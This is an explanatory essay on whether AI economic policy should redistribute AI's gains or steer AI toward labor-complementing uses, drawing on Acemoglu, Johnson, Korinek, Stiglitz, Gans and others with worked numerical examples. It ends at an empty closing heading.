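# Should AI economic policy redistribute the gains from AI or steer AI toward uses that complement workers?

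## The two policies and the arguments for each

Artificial intelligence may make economies much richer without making most workers richer, because a firm that replaces people with software can keep what it used to spend on their wages. Economists and policy writers who want workers to share in the gains propose two kinds of policy. Steering pushes developers and employers toward AI that raises demand for human labor. For example, a government could change the tax code so that a firm pays no more tax when it hires a person than when it buys software for the same job. Redistribution leaves the choice of technology to the market and transfers income or ownership afterwards. For example, a government could tax the profits of firms that buy the software and pay out the money, perhaps as a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. A government can do both,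 and most writers who favor one accept some of the other, but they disagree about which governments should rely on more.

The case for steering depends on a difference between kinds of technology. Labor-complementing AI makes human work more valuable to employers. *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of software that lets a car mechanic work more precisely. Labor-replacing AI does work that employers used to pay people to do, which lowers demand for those people, as an industrial robot does on an assembly line. A technology can also create new tasks for people. Eighty years ago, nobody worked as an MRI radiologist, a network engineer or an IT security specialist.

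The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Average pay equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker, so if each worker produces $100,000 a year and the labor share is 60 percent, average pay is $60,000. Pay can therefore stagnate because the labor share is falling or because output per worker is barely growing.

### Why higher productivity need not raise wages

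The best-known case for steering is *Power and Progress* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, MIT economists and Nobel laureates. They dispute the "productivity bandwagon", their name for the belief that any technology that raises productivity will in time raise wages too. They argue that this belief goes wrong because "productivity" usually means average output per worker, while an employer deciding whether to hire cares about marginal productivity, which is the output one more worker would add.

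Suppose ten packers in a warehouse ship 1,000 parcels a day. The owner installs machines, keeps two people to watch them, and still ships 1,000. Output per worker has risen from 100 parcels a day to 500, but a third worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise the pay of the two who remain.

Many economists expect the average and marginal products of labor to rise together because they do in the standard textbook formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function. It sets output at Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), where K is capital, L is labor, A is the state of technology and a is a constant between 0 and 1. The marginal product of labor is (1−a)·Y/L, a fixed fraction of the average product, Y/L. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that a real economy need not follow this formula. When machines take over tasks, the fraction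 can shrink, and if it shrinks faster than output per worker grows, wages fall.

They argue that automation can still help workers in two ways. If it cuts costs enough, the industry sells much more and hires people for the tasks machines cannot do, or its suppliers and customers expand, as the oil, steel and chemical industries did when cars were mass-produced. The second and stronger way is by creating new tasks. Henry Ford's factories automated a great deal, but they also needed more designers, machine operators, technicians and clerks than anyone had needed before.

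Neither route works with what Acemoglu and Johnson call "so-so automation", which replaces workers but saves very little. Their example is the self-checkout kiosk. The shop employs fewer cashiers and customers scan their own groceries, but food gets no cheaper, so nobody has extra money to spend on things other workers make. Acemoglu and Johnson say the problem began in the United States around 1970. For a century before then, automation and the creation of new tasks had roughly kept pace. Afterwards automation continued, but the creation of new tasks slowed, most of all for people without a four-year degree.

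The last step of the argument concerns power. Engineers can usually develop the same knowledge in several directions, and Acemoglu and Johnson hold that the direction follows the interests and outlook of whoever chooses it. Owners who answer to nobody tend to pick machines that cut wage costs or monitor workers more closely. Even a technology that makes workers more valuable may not raise their pay if they have no vote and no union. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review* of *Power and Progress*, argues that this part has little content, because the book defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives and counts persuasion as a form of it. Power defined that way can explain any outcome. His criticism of the definition is fair, but the claims about votes and unions are narrower and can be tested.

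### Cotton workers in early industrial Britain

The book's main historical test is the British cotton industry, and the 2024 paper gives the figures. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labor in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. Machines displaced some home spinners, but cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who still worked by hand. Handloom weavers did very well from about 1780 to 1800, and many former spinners took up the trade.

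Mechanization then reached weaving, and the number of power looms in Britain rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to 14,150 in 1820. A handloom weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, a loss of more than half after adjusting for prices. Few weavers could move to the factories, which employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, compared with some 240,000 at handlooms. Fewer than one in ten adult men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together, while factory owners quietly agreed not to hire workers who had left one another's factories. The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce demand for labor, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real wages across the economy were roughly flat until at least the 1820s.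 Broad gains came mostly after 1850, when railways and heavy industry created new tasks and workers were winning the vote and legal status for their unions.

No one in this debate denies that the weavers were ruined, but the cause is less simple than the story suggests. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton, near Manchester, were already falling soon after 1800, when there were hardly any power looms. Some of the fall may have come from crowding, since almost anyone could enter the trade and the number of weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820.

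The larger dispute is about the whole economy, where Smith replies that wages grew slowly because productivity grew slowly. He relies on the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) calculates that output per worker rose 15.9 percent between 1770 and 1820, while workers' real earnings rose 11.6 percent. The gap was small, and both increases were tiny for half a century. The gap widened after 1820, and by 1830 the total gain in output per worker was about 1.7 times the gain in earnings, but by 1850 the gap was small again.

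Crafts also recalculated the labor share. Robert Allen had earlier estimated that it fell from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 44.4 percent in 1860. Allen had to compare output with wages adjusted for the cost of living, and the goods workers bought (largely food) did not get cheaper as fast as the goods they made. Crafts used newer price data for all of national output, as the definition of the labor share requires, and found that the share rose from 55.8 percent to 60.2 percent. Profits did become a much larger part of national income by 1860, but the increase came out of landowners' share. Population was also growing more than twice as fast as the pre-industrial economy could have absorbed without a fall in wages, so by older patterns real wages should have dropped by about a quarter. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) conclude that the older estimates put workers' incomes in this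 period too low. They built their series from people hired by the year, so they did not have to guess how many days a laborer worked.

Acemoglu and Johnson can partly answer this with their own theory, in which so-so automation raises productivity only a little, so they would expect slow productivity growth. But they would also expect the labor share to fall, and by Crafts's figures it did not. Smith adds that Chinese garment workers later used the descendants of the same machines while their wages soared, and that incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990 with clothing as its main industry. Cotton weaving therefore supports the limited claim that a booming, inventive industry can leave its own workers poorer for a generation, but it is weak evidence that automation moved national income from labor to capital.

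### Why not let the market choose and share the money afterwards?

If AI does hold wages down, a government could leave the technology alone and compensate people. Acemoglu, in *The AI road not taken*, an essay from 2021, gives several reasons for not relying on this. One is a standard market failure. When a company invents something that creates new tasks, much of the benefit goes to workers whose wages rise and to later firms that find products to make with those tasks, so the company has too little reason to invest. Another is that researchers and companies crowd into whichever approach to AI is ahead, even where a different one would yield more, and switching gets harder every year. The current approach, in his view, is to match human abilities one after another, which leads naturally to replacing people. He adds that the market's recent record is poor. Better technology, as opposed to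 more labor or capital, added close to 2 percentage points a year to American growth from 1920 to 1970, but only a little above 0.5 in the three decades before he wrote.

Acemoglu's remaining reason is political. Transfers last only as long as voters and governments maintain them, and he doubts that democracy can work if most people have no meaningful employment. He grants that taxes and the safety net mattered a great deal in the twentieth century, but he considers them "a supporting pillar" and good jobs more important. He attributes even the Nordic countries' success, which people often credit to redistribution, to industry-wide wage agreements that gave firms reason to become more productive.

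*Power and Progress* criticizes UBI more harshly than transfers in general. In passages that Michael Roberts quotes in a review, Acemoglu and Johnson object that UBI pays people who do not need it and so costs more and achieves less than targeted benefits. They cite studies in which people would give up considerable sums to keep working. They also think UBI flatters the technology elite by casting them as the talented few who generously finance everyone else. Acemoglu had already called UBI "defeatist" in a debate with the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, *Is Universal Basic Income a good idea?* (2021). Instead of paying every adult $1,000 a month, he would use the half that goes to better-off people to guarantee a minimum of around $2,000 to those at the bottom, and subsidize low earnings so that work still pays. Varoufakis answered that an unconditional income, unlike any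 targeted benefit, lets a worker refuse a bad job. On that view, UBI gives workers more of the power that Acemoglu and Johnson say they lack.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson also focuses on bargaining power. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that people whom machines complement stay indispensable and can bargain over pay and in politics, while people whom machines replace lose both kinds of leverage. The trap is the state in which wealth and power are so concentrated that people without power cannot improve their position. A population that depends on transfers would then depend on the goodwill of the people who fund them. Brynjolfsson objects to the excessive incentives that technologists, executives and policymakers currently have to choose automation, not to automation itself.

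### The case for redistribution

Defenders of redistribution argue that producing wealth and dividing it are separate jobs, and that governments are much better at the second. The blogger bturtel, in *AI Won't Create a Permanent Underclass*, wants the state to interfere as little as possible in how firms make things, let total output grow as large as it can, and save "a meaningful slice for everyone". If a robot can lay cable more cheaply than an electrician, a country that allows it to do so has more to share and can compensate the electrician out of the savings. Redistribution also covers people whom steering would miss, such as those who cannot work.

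Redistribution can use old, familiar tools. Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, separates AI's direct harms from its effect on who gets the income. The direct harms, such as chatbots that help pupils cheat, are hard to foresee, and each will need its own remedy. For the effect on income, it matters little which technology is the cause, so Bruenig thinks "the most boring, well-established social democratic policy approaches" will do. A government that taxes and insures people in general does not need to predict which occupations AI will affect. The economics blog interfluidity goes further and calls a universal welfare state the social precondition of rapid technical change, presumably because people whose income does not depend on one job have less reason to resist its automation.

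Redistribution has its own cost, the transfer loss, which is the part of each dollar taken from one group that never reaches the other. Some of it goes to administration, and some is lost because high taxes and generous benefits can discourage work. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* replies that automation should ease this worry, because the less an economy needs human labor, the less it loses when some people work less. This is a good reply for a future in which machines do most things, but it helps much less during a long transition in which most people still work and the economy still needs them to. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have built a formal model of when steering is worth more than redistribution.

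Smith would raise workers' pay without requiring officials to judge technologies in advance, a task he thinks they would fail at. He proposes wage subsidies funded by a tax on capital income, sector-wide bargaining between unions and employers, and seats for workers on company boards. If the state tops up wages, a firm that finds a way to make its staff worth more gets a bigger rebate, so firms have a reason to look for technology that complements workers. This is arguably still a form of steering, since the subsidy changes which machines are worth buying, but no official has to decide whether a given product is good for labor.

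Politics remains the main weakness of redistribution. Bruenig reports a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic research firm, in which 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating good-paying jobs and only 17 percent favored direct income support. That fits Acemoglu's fear that transfers would have weak public support. But steering faces political obstacles too. Companies strong enough to block a tax on their profits are probably strong enough to block rules about what they build, and workers in nineteenth-century Britain had to win the vote and the right to organize before they could press for either kind of policy.

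### Those who reject both

Some writers want neither policy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) welcomes faster technical change and dismisses UBI. Reason's review of *Power and Progress*, titled *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, defends "decentralized, unplanned, unsupervised innovation" and doubts that professors can predict technology any better than past planners did. In August 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, which attacks a report on "pro-worker AI" by three MIT economists. It summarizes its view as "no pain, no gain" and mocks the idea that a laid-off worker is "headed straight for the UBI dole". It argues that much of the rise in living standards has come from doing old tasks with fewer people,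 that many of those tasks were miserable, and that a country that suppresses such technology will lose investment and jobs to countries that do not. Its one remedy for displaced workers is training and help in changing jobs. As evidence, it cites Bureau of Labor Statistics findings that about 66 percent of people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again, including 74.5 percent of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those back in full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. But about a third of the displaced workers were not working when surveyed, and the figures cover layoffs of every kind, in a labor market where most employers still needed people for most tasks.

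## Deciding how much to steer and how much to redistribute

If a government could compensate everyone AI hurts, at no cost, it would not need to steer AI to protect incomes. Since 2017, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia University have studied what a government should do when compensation is costly or incomplete. Their answer depends mainly on how much money is lost in redistributing it and how much employers still need human work.

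### When compensation can leave everyone better off

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, ask when a technology that replaces workers can make some people better off and nobody worse off (a Pareto improvement). They imagine a world in which people can buy insurance before they know whether they will be workers or inventors. Workers in that world would insure themselves against falling wages, and when AI arrived, the winners would pay the losers. Nobody can buy such insurance in practice, partly because an insurer would have had to write the policy before anyone could describe AI. Taxing the winners afterwards makes up for this missing market, because a complete insurance market would have produced the same payments. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore think people who oppose such taxes in the name of free markets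 have misunderstood how an ideal market would work.

Whether AI can benefit everyone depends on the cost of redistribution. If redistribution costs nothing and markets otherwise work well, any technology that raises output can benefit everyone, because the winners can compensate the losers and still gain. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model in which AI raises some workers' pay and cuts that of others. Taxing the first group and giving the money to the second can leave both better off than without AI, but the tax rate has to keep rising as AI improves.

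Even when everyone could gain from a technology, some people may not. Korinek and Stiglitz call the Luddites' resistance to textile machines a rational response by people who expected no compensation. If too much value is lost in transferring the gains, it may be impossible to compensate workers fully. A technology that raises output can then reduce welfare, at least as judged by anyone who cares enough about inequality.

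Korinek and Stiglitz are fairly hopeful that compensation is affordable, because a government can share the gains by changing patent and competition law as well as taxes. They also expect that once machines can do people's work and firms can build unlimited numbers of them, the gains will go to the owners of whatever remains scarce, such as land. A government can tax things in fixed supply without discouraging production. Costinot and Werning (2019) are more hopeful still, and find that technological progress is always welcome even when the government has only a limited set of taxes. But that set includes a tax on firms that use the new technology, so their result assumes the government can steer.

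### Why a government might give up some output

The later paper, *Steering Technological Progress*, examines what to do when compensation is costly or impossible. It has gone through several drafts since 2020. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) set out the reasoning most fully.

In the model, a planner chooses a technology, A, and divides its output, F(A), to make total welfare, W = Σ θ_i·u_i(c_i), as large as possible. Here c_i is what person i consumes, u_i is the benefit they get from it, and θ_i is the weight the planner gives them. If transfers are free, the only limit is that total consumption cannot exceed output, so the technology matters only through how much it produces. The planner therefore chooses the technology that produces the most, whoever it favors, and then redistributes the output until one more dollar would add the same weighted benefit, θ_i·u_i′(c_i), whoever received it. Competitive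 firms choose the same technology because it is also the most profitable, so this planner has no reason to steer.

Without transfers, people live on what the market pays for their labor and capital, and A affects each income separately. The planner now wants

Σ θ_i·u_i′(c_i)·(∂c_i/∂A) = 0,

where ∂c_i/∂A is the change in person i's income when the technology changes slightly. The market instead settles where Σ ∂c_i/∂A = 0, since the changes in people's incomes add up to the change in output. The market counts every dollar equally, while the planner counts a dollar for more when it goes to someone who has little. At the market's choice, a small change of technology leaves total output almost the same but can move income from rich to poor. The planner will take that trade, and keep taking it until the lost output outweighs the benefit.

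A government could bring firms to the planner's choice with a tax on the technology. If utility is scaled so that an extra dollar is worth 1 on average, the tax is

τ = −Σ_h (∂w_h/∂A)·Cov(u′, ℓ_h).

The sum runs over the factors of production, such as unskilled labor, skilled labor and capital. The first term, ∂w_h/∂A, is how much the technology raises the pay of factor h. The second term is the covariance between how much people need an extra dollar and how much of the factor they own, which is positive for a factor owned mostly by poor people. So the government taxes a technology that lowers the pay of factors owned by the poor, and subsidizes one that raises it. In slides from 2022, Korinek and Stiglitz contrast Google Maps, which let millions of people earn money as drivers, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which threaten to put millions of drivers out of work.

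### How helping workers can lower their pay

Reading the rule as "subsidize whatever makes workers more productive" can backfire. Ride-hailing apps match drivers with passengers, so drivers spend less of the day looking for a fare. In an undated memo, *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek lists Uber and Lyft among the technologies that increase demand for labor. The 2021 draft of *Steering Technological Progress* says instead that drivers' returns seem to have fallen.

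Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose 100 drivers together give 1,000 rides a day at $10 a ride, so each driver takes in $100. An app then lets each driver give 25 percent more rides. If a 1 percent cut in fares attracts only 0.5 percent more rides, the fare has to drop to $6.40 before passengers want all 1,250 rides, and each driver takes in $80. If a 1 percent cut attracts 2 percent more rides, the fare drops only to about $8.94, and each driver takes in about $112. The same app can therefore lower or raise drivers' earnings, depending on how strongly demand responds to the price.

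The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. If firms cannot easily substitute capital for labor, making each worker more productive is like adding workers, and their pay falls relative to the return on capital. Making machines more productive is then better for wages, because it raises the value of the scarce workers who use them. Korinek and Stiglitz consider this the more plausible case, so their planner favors innovations that augment capital. An official choosing which AI to subsidize therefore has to consider more than whether a product helps people do their jobs.

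### How the cost of steering grows

The paper's example of automation shows how much output a government has to give up. The economy produces its output from many tasks, each done either by capital or by people, and

output = (K/A)^A × (L/(1−A))^(1−A).

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labor, and A is now the fraction of tasks that firms automate. The formula resembles Cobb–Douglas, in which the exponent on capital is also capital's share of income. Here that exponent is A, so the fraction of tasks that firms automate also determines how income is divided between capital and labor. The numbers that follow illustrate the formula and do not describe any real country.

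Suppose K = 0.4 and L = 0.6. Output peaks at 1 when A = 0.4, because each automated task then gets one unit of capital and each human task gets one unit of labor. Owners receive 0.4 and workers receive 0.6. With less automation, capital is concentrated in too few tasks and workers are spread too thinly over the rest.

If the government cuts A to 0.39, owners lose 0.0101 and workers gain 0.0099, so only 2 percent of the owners' loss is wasted. Hardly any real tax and benefit system wastes so little. If the government cuts A to 0.3, owners lose 0.106 and workers gain 0.085, so 20 percent is wasted. The second cut is ten times as large as the first but loses about a hundred times as much output, because output changes little near its peak and falls faster further from it. Steering therefore wastes less than an inefficient transfer only when the cut to A is small.

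The example also shows how to combine the two policies. If transfers lose 20 cents of every dollar, the government should steer until the last dollar it moves by steering also loses 20 cents, and move the rest by transfer. In this economy that point comes at an A of about 0.35, which raises workers' income from 0.60 to about 0.65. Steering further, to an A of 0.3, would lose nearly 40 cents of the last dollar moved, although the average loss would be only 20 cents. If transfers lost nothing, the government should not steer at all. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), the newest version of the paper, state the general result that steering is worth more when the safety net is less efficient.

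All of this assumes the government knows what A is and can set it exactly. A real government will sometimes tax the wrong products, and those mistakes waste output too.

### What changes as labor loses value

Now suppose AI has improved so much that K = 0.9 and L = 0.1. If the government does nothing, output is still 1, but workers receive only 0.1. Steering can raise their income to at most about 0.30, by cutting automation from 90 percent of tasks to about 52 percent. Output then falls to about 0.63, so owners lose 0.57 while workers gain 0.20. A transfer that took the same amount from owners and wasted half of it would have raised workers' income by 0.28.

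The table shows the most that steering can do for workers as labor's contribution shrinks, with output before steering held at 1.

| Workers' income before steering | Highest income steering can give them | Their gain | Output that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The possible gain rises at first and then falls, while the lost output keeps growing. Korinek and Stiglitz find a similar pattern in the 2026 version of their paper. As technology makes labor less valuable, the benefits of steering increase up to a critical threshold, then decline, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. The formulas in their 2025 version suggest why. As wages fall, the government has to transfer more, and each further dollar costs more to transfer than the last, so supporting wages directly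 becomes more useful. But steering works only by changing wages. Once labor adds almost nothing to output, no choice of technology changes wages much, and the government has to transfer money instead.

The theory does not predict when an economy will cross the threshold, but it does suggest an order for the policies, which Korinek lays out in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*. He would steer AI toward complementing workers now, to gain time, and meanwhile build institutions that can support people when their labor is worth little. One of his suggestions is a basic income that starts small and grows automatically with non-labor income.

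Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, also recommend steering for a limited time, but for a different reason. They find that a government should tax robots until today's routine workers, who can no longer switch to other kinds of work, have retired. After that, the best tax is zero. In their model people choose their skills, so presumably younger workers can avoid the occupations that robots are taking over. Doing so would help them less if AI could also do the work in other occupations.

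Steering could still be useful after the threshold, because jobs give people more than money. Employers have too little reason to care whether a technology makes work pleasant or meaningful, and Korinek and Stiglitz show that a planner should give these qualities more weight as the payment everyone receives grows. But Korinek and Juelfs (2020), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, find that a planner would gradually phase out work as machines produce more, beginning with people who have low productivity and job satisfaction.

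### Do competing firms automate too much?

In the basic version of Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the market maximizes output, and the government intervenes only to change who gets it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that the market can also lead firms to automate more than would maximize their combined profits. When a firm lays off workers, they have less to spend, and most of the lost sales would have gone to other firms.

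With the paper's illustrative values and a wage of $100, AI does the same work for $30, so a firm saves $70 on each task it automates, before the cost of fitting AI into the business. The worker who loses the job recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and so loses $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. Seven firms share the market equally, so the firm that automated loses only $5 of those sales.

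Integration costs rise as a firm automates more, from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. A firm that saves $70 and loses $5 in sales on each task it automates keeps going until the next task costs $65 to integrate, so it automates 65 percent of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 in lost sales and stop at 35 percent. In general, each firm automates (s − d/N)/k of its tasks, while the share that maximizes their combined profit is (s − d)/k, where s is the saving per task, d is the sales lost across all firms per task, N is the number of firms and k is how steeply integration costs rise. Even a firm that foresees the problem does best by automating 65 percent, whatever its rivals do. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

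Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a UBI does not correct this. If everyone gets the same payment, sales rise by the same amount whether or not a firm automates, so automating one more task is as profitable as before. A tax on profits also fails, because it takes the same fraction of whatever the firm earns and leaves the most profitable choice unchanged. A tax of $30 on each automated task would work, because each firm would then face the full $35.

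A supporter of UBI can reply that its purpose is to protect people's incomes, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree that it does. They also say their result does not apply to every kind of UBI. Their UBI is a fixed sum, and one that grew as wages disappeared would replace the missing sales. Firms would still automate heavily, but doing so would no longer shrink one another's markets. This reply works within the model, but the payments would be large. Replacing all the lost pay in the example would take $70 per automated task, which is the firm's entire saving before integration costs. A smaller program that gave workers a share of profits would do much less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that profit sharing narrows the gap without closing it, and by their formula a 50 percent share would reduce automation in the example only from 65 percent to about 64 percent.

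The argument also depends heavily on how displaced workers fare. If they end up in better-paid jobs, the effect reverses and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past had large, lasting earnings losses. But total spending doesn't always fall when workers lose earnings. In the basic model, owners spend none of their gains on the industry's products, and no central bank or finance ministry tries to keep demand up. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of their assumptions and still find some excess automation. This gives a reason to tax automation even if transfers were free, but the 65 and 35 percent figures are only illustrative and shouldn't be used to set a tax rate.

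### Will a state keep paying people it does not need?

The case for shifting to redistribution assumes that a government will still be willing to pay for it when labor has lost its value. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt this in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays that compares advanced AI to oil. A state that depends on taxes from its people's work has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, but one that depends on oil can neglect them, as many oil states do. If AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, that government would have less reason to keep paying everyone else. Acemoglu worries that voters will not support transfers for long, while Drago and Laine worry that what voters want may matter less.

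Korinek and Stiglitz anticipated part of this problem in their 2017 paper. They note that innovators once had an interest in publicly funded education because they needed skilled workers, and may lose that interest when machines are smart enough. They also warn that people who grow very rich from AI may use their influence to resist redistribution, and that workers have little reason to believe a promise of help that keeps being postponed.

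One reply is that oil does not ruin every country. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Governments also pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, because pensioners vote. These examples show that a state can keep supporting people whose labor it does not need, but neither is quite the same case. Pensioners paid into the system for decades and have working relatives who expect pensions of their own, and Norway still taxes a working population.

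A second reply is that the argument also counts against steering. A government that can ignore its people has no more reason to protect their jobs than to send them money. Drago and Laine favor AI that keeps people economically useful, together with stronger democratic institutions. This makes sense while steering still works, because workers whom employers need can strike and the state still wants their taxes. But if Korinek and Stiglitz are right about the threshold, steering can no longer raise wages at about the time the danger Drago and Laine describe becomes most serious. Workers would therefore do better to secure legal claims on the income from AI earlier, while employers and governments still need them.

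## Steering AI toward uses that complement workers

To steer AI, a government first has to know which kinds to encourage. The most detailed guide is *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the report that ITIF attacked. In it, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Many useful technologies don't meet this definition, and the three economists don't argue that governments should discourage all of them.

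### Five kinds of technology

They sort technologies into five categories, which differ in what they do to the value of workers' expertise and to the labor share.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change |
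| Capital-augmenting: makes machines better at tasks they already do | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automating: takes over tasks from workers | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-leveling: lets less expert workers do an expert's task | A device that lets a medical technician read blood oxygen without a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |
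| New task-creating: produces work that nobody did before | Fiber-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Rises | Rises |

Only technology that creates new tasks counts as unambiguously good for workers. A better tool lets electricians install more cable, but the price of installation may fall by more than their output rises, as fares can with a ride-hailing app. Technology that makes a skill easier to acquire helps newcomers but may hurt people who already had the skill. A new task has no experienced workers to displace, and employers have to pay for expertise that is still scarce.

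Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earned a median of $79,000 in the United States in 2024. An "Automator" uses a camera on a hard hat to tell an untrained person which screw to turn. Even if airlines hired more people to use it, they would stop paying for training they no longer needed. An "Assistant" suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and provides practice on realistic faults. Mechanics can then handle rarer problems, but junior mechanics can also compete for work that used to go to senior ones. "Liftoff" trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no existing technicians who would face new competition.

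New tasks matter a lot in the long run. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks don't always pay well or go to the people who lost the old ones. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly low-paid warehouse and delivery jobs that required common skills. Much of the new work since 1980 has been in jobs that often require a degree, which did little for the factory and office workers displaced by automation.

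### Can anyone recognize the right AI in advance?

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition contradicts itself. Gans argues that expertise pays well partly because few people have it, so a technology that expands what workers can do will often make their expertise less valuable. Education does this too, as when universal schooling ended the large advantage held by the few people who could read and write. The five categories would class schooling as having mixed effects on workers, yet hardly anyone would call it bad for them.

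Acemoglu and colleagues could accept all of this, since they say that leveling has many benefits and that "pro-worker" does not mean the same as "socially desirable". But Gans's point still matters for policy, because a government that subsidized only unambiguously pro-worker AI would turn down tools that help many poorly paid people but do some harm to a smaller number of well-paid ones. One of the report's own success stories looks like such a tool. A Chinese delivery platform gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that turns their text into speech and customers' speech into text. Their customer ratings had been worse than other couriers', and the chatbot closed the gap. It created no new task, and it presumably made those couriers stronger competitors for the same deliveries.

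Noah Smith doubts that anyone can know a technology's effects before it exists. He writes in Noahpinion that some leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed instead. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) gives another example, the cash machine, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. *Power and Progress* proposes subsidizing technologies that raise the labor share, but Smith replies that this only replaces one guess with another. He also quotes the book's concession that automation taxes are "currently not practical" because automation is so hard to distinguish from other uses of digital technology.

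Even after a technology has spread, judgments about its effect on workers can depend on the measure used. Smith lists six studies, from countries including Canada, Spain and Japan, that link robots or other automation to higher employment. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu responds to this kind of evidence by saying that automation clearly lowers the labor share within firms and industries, though it need not lower wages. Both findings can be true, because a factory that installs robots may win customers from its rivals and hire more people while spending a smaller fraction of its income on wages. An official might therefore subsidize robots if judging them by employment, but tax them if judging them by the labor share.

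Officials also cannot always tell from a tool's design whether it will complement workers. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an assistant for cleaners, many of them with disabilities, that explains how to remove a stain and checks the finished work by camera. They guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to direct, monitor and dismiss its Flex delivery drivers. They approve of the assistant because its makers want to give workers more autonomy, but admit that employers might eventually find it more profitable to use it as Amazon uses the Flex app.

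When Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu in July 2026 what regulation for pro-worker AI would look like, Acemoglu said he had never argued for a regulator who decides which AI is pro-worker and permits only that. He said change has to start with the ambitions of technology companies, with public policy in "a supporting role". According to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), he also argues in an essay in *The Humanist Review of AI* that no single policy will be enough, and that government should create demand for pro-worker tools, demonstrate that they work, keep markets open and invest in infrastructure.

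In October 2026 Acemoglu and Gans debated AI on Twitter, and Gans (2026) collected their posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu argues that if AI will shape a democratic society's future, "its direction is for democratic institutions to decide". Gans prefers to let people experiment and deal with the harm afterwards. Acemoglu's two positions are compatible if voters set the incentives and firms choose the products. But AI's direction would then depend mostly on the incentives, because companies are unlikely to give up profitable automation just because the public conversation has changed.

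### Why the market might choose badly

Gans and AEI both ask what the market fails to price. One answer in the report concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because they have a union or because their firm has a very profitable product. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and could produce $20 an hour in another job, and a machine that does the same work costs $25 an hour. The firm saves $5 an hour by using the machine, but the economy spends $25 to free labor worth $20, so total output falls by $5. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do target automation at tasks where workers earn such a premium.

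Another explanation is a coordination failure. Businesses plan around automation because they expect technology companies to offer nothing else, and technology companies build automation because they expect businesses to want it. Start-ups also build automation, since many hope to sell to the large companies or be bought by one.

These are real market failures, so Gans is wrong if he thinks there are none, but their size is uncertain. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes to automation, and that their evidence is anecdotal. In the Brookings version of their abstract, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, while in the working-paper version, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, write that they "may lead to underinvestment".

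### Does AI still need people?

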